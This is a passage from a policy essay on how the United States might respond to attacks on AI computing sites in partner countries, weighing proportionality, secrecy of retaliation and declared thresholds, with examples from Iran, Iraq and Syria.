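The patron should start by providing defences and replacement computing, which it can do at once because neither requires proof of who attacked. Sanctions should follow once the evidence is good enough to share with allies. A cyber operation or a strike can wait for firmer proof and the host's agreement, unless the attack is still under way and destroying the launchers may be the only way to stop the next drones.

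Retaliation is harder to justify when an attack destroys property than when it kills people. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone worth more than $100 million. Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment, saying it would have killed about 150 people and was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". That December a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. Two days later the United States bombed the militia it held responsible, killing at least 25 people, and within a week it had killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Other things had changed in those six months, including an assault on the US embassy in Baghdad, but the two decisions fit the common view that lethal retaliation is justified only when the original attack killed someone.

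The law also favours restraint, since force in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate. Servers can be replaced, so a government that kills people over them will struggle to persuade its allies that it had to. The case for force is much stronger if the attack caused a hospital's systems to fail and patients died, or if it was clearly one of a series.

A patron can also respond to property damage by damaging the attacker's property. When the US Navy destroyed Iranian oil platforms in October 1987, after the missile attack on the *Sea Isle City*, it gave the crews 20 minutes to leave. The equivalent today might be striking a drone factory at night, when it is empty. Despite the Navy's restraint, the International Court of Justice still ruled in 2003 that the attacks on the platforms did not qualify as self-defence.

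### Explaining it

If the United States secretly wrecks the computers of the unit that launched the drones, the attacker will know it was punished and may think harder next time. But the host's citizens, investors, insurers and other possible attackers will see only a burnt building and conclude that the United States did nothing. The reported cyber operation after Abqaiq had this problem, since Saudi Arabia could hardly reassure anyone by citing a response that Washington had not acknowledged.

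Secrecy also hides the patron's methods and spares the attacker public humiliation, which makes it easier for the attacker to stop. But if the attacker mistakes the patron's sabotage for an ordinary breakdown, even the deterrent effect disappears. A reasonable compromise is to tell the host's leaders what happened and say publicly only that the patron has responded.

The patron should avoid exaggerating the damage to justify its response. IBTimes UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* reports that experts interviewed by CNN doubted that attacks on Gulf data centres could cause the American economic crisis Rezaei predicted, though Gulf countries could suffer considerable losses. A president who called a strike on Abu Dhabi a blow to the whole American economy would make the target more attractive to Iran.

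### Announcing thresholds in advance

Gekker and colleagues argue that a government without a declared policy has to improvise after an attack, so it risks escalation without having had a chance to prevent the attack. The classified part of their proposed strategy would match kinds of hostile action, such as stealing weights, sabotaging infrastructure or coercing staff, to levels of response. It would also set out how to act when the attacker denies responsibility. The public part would be deliberately vaguer. No US government office is currently in charge of writing the strategy.

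Even a vague public statement has risks. If a government names AI sites as strategic assets, an enemy learns that they are valuable and perhaps vulnerable, a risk the proposal acknowledges. A threshold can also embarrass the government that sets it. In 2012 President Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line. When a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus a year later, he prepared a strike but didn't carry it out. Syria agreed to give up its declared chemical weapons, which was a real gain, but Gulf governments mostly remembered that he had not carried out the strike.

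The proposal does not discuss allied hosts, and vagueness is harder to manage with them. If Washington published a list of protected sites that included Japan and Finland but left out the UAE, Iran could take that as permission to attack sites there. Without a list, every host can hope it is covered, including some that are not.

The public statement would be safer if it described the effects of an attack instead of the buildings covered. Washington could say that it will respond to any attack on computing in a partner country that kills people or cuts off essential services, whoever owns the site, and that the response may be economic, cyber or military. This would cover a small provider that hospitals rely on but not a warehouse of idle chips. The classified part would contain the plans for each host country, and American officials would privately tell each government what to expect, even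 if that is little help.

Washington could also publish a timetable for help, such as a call between leaders on the first day, a technical team within three days and a decision on extra air defences within a week. A president can keep that promise without going to war, and the Emiratis would probably have valued it after the Houthi attacks on Abu Dhabi in January 2022.
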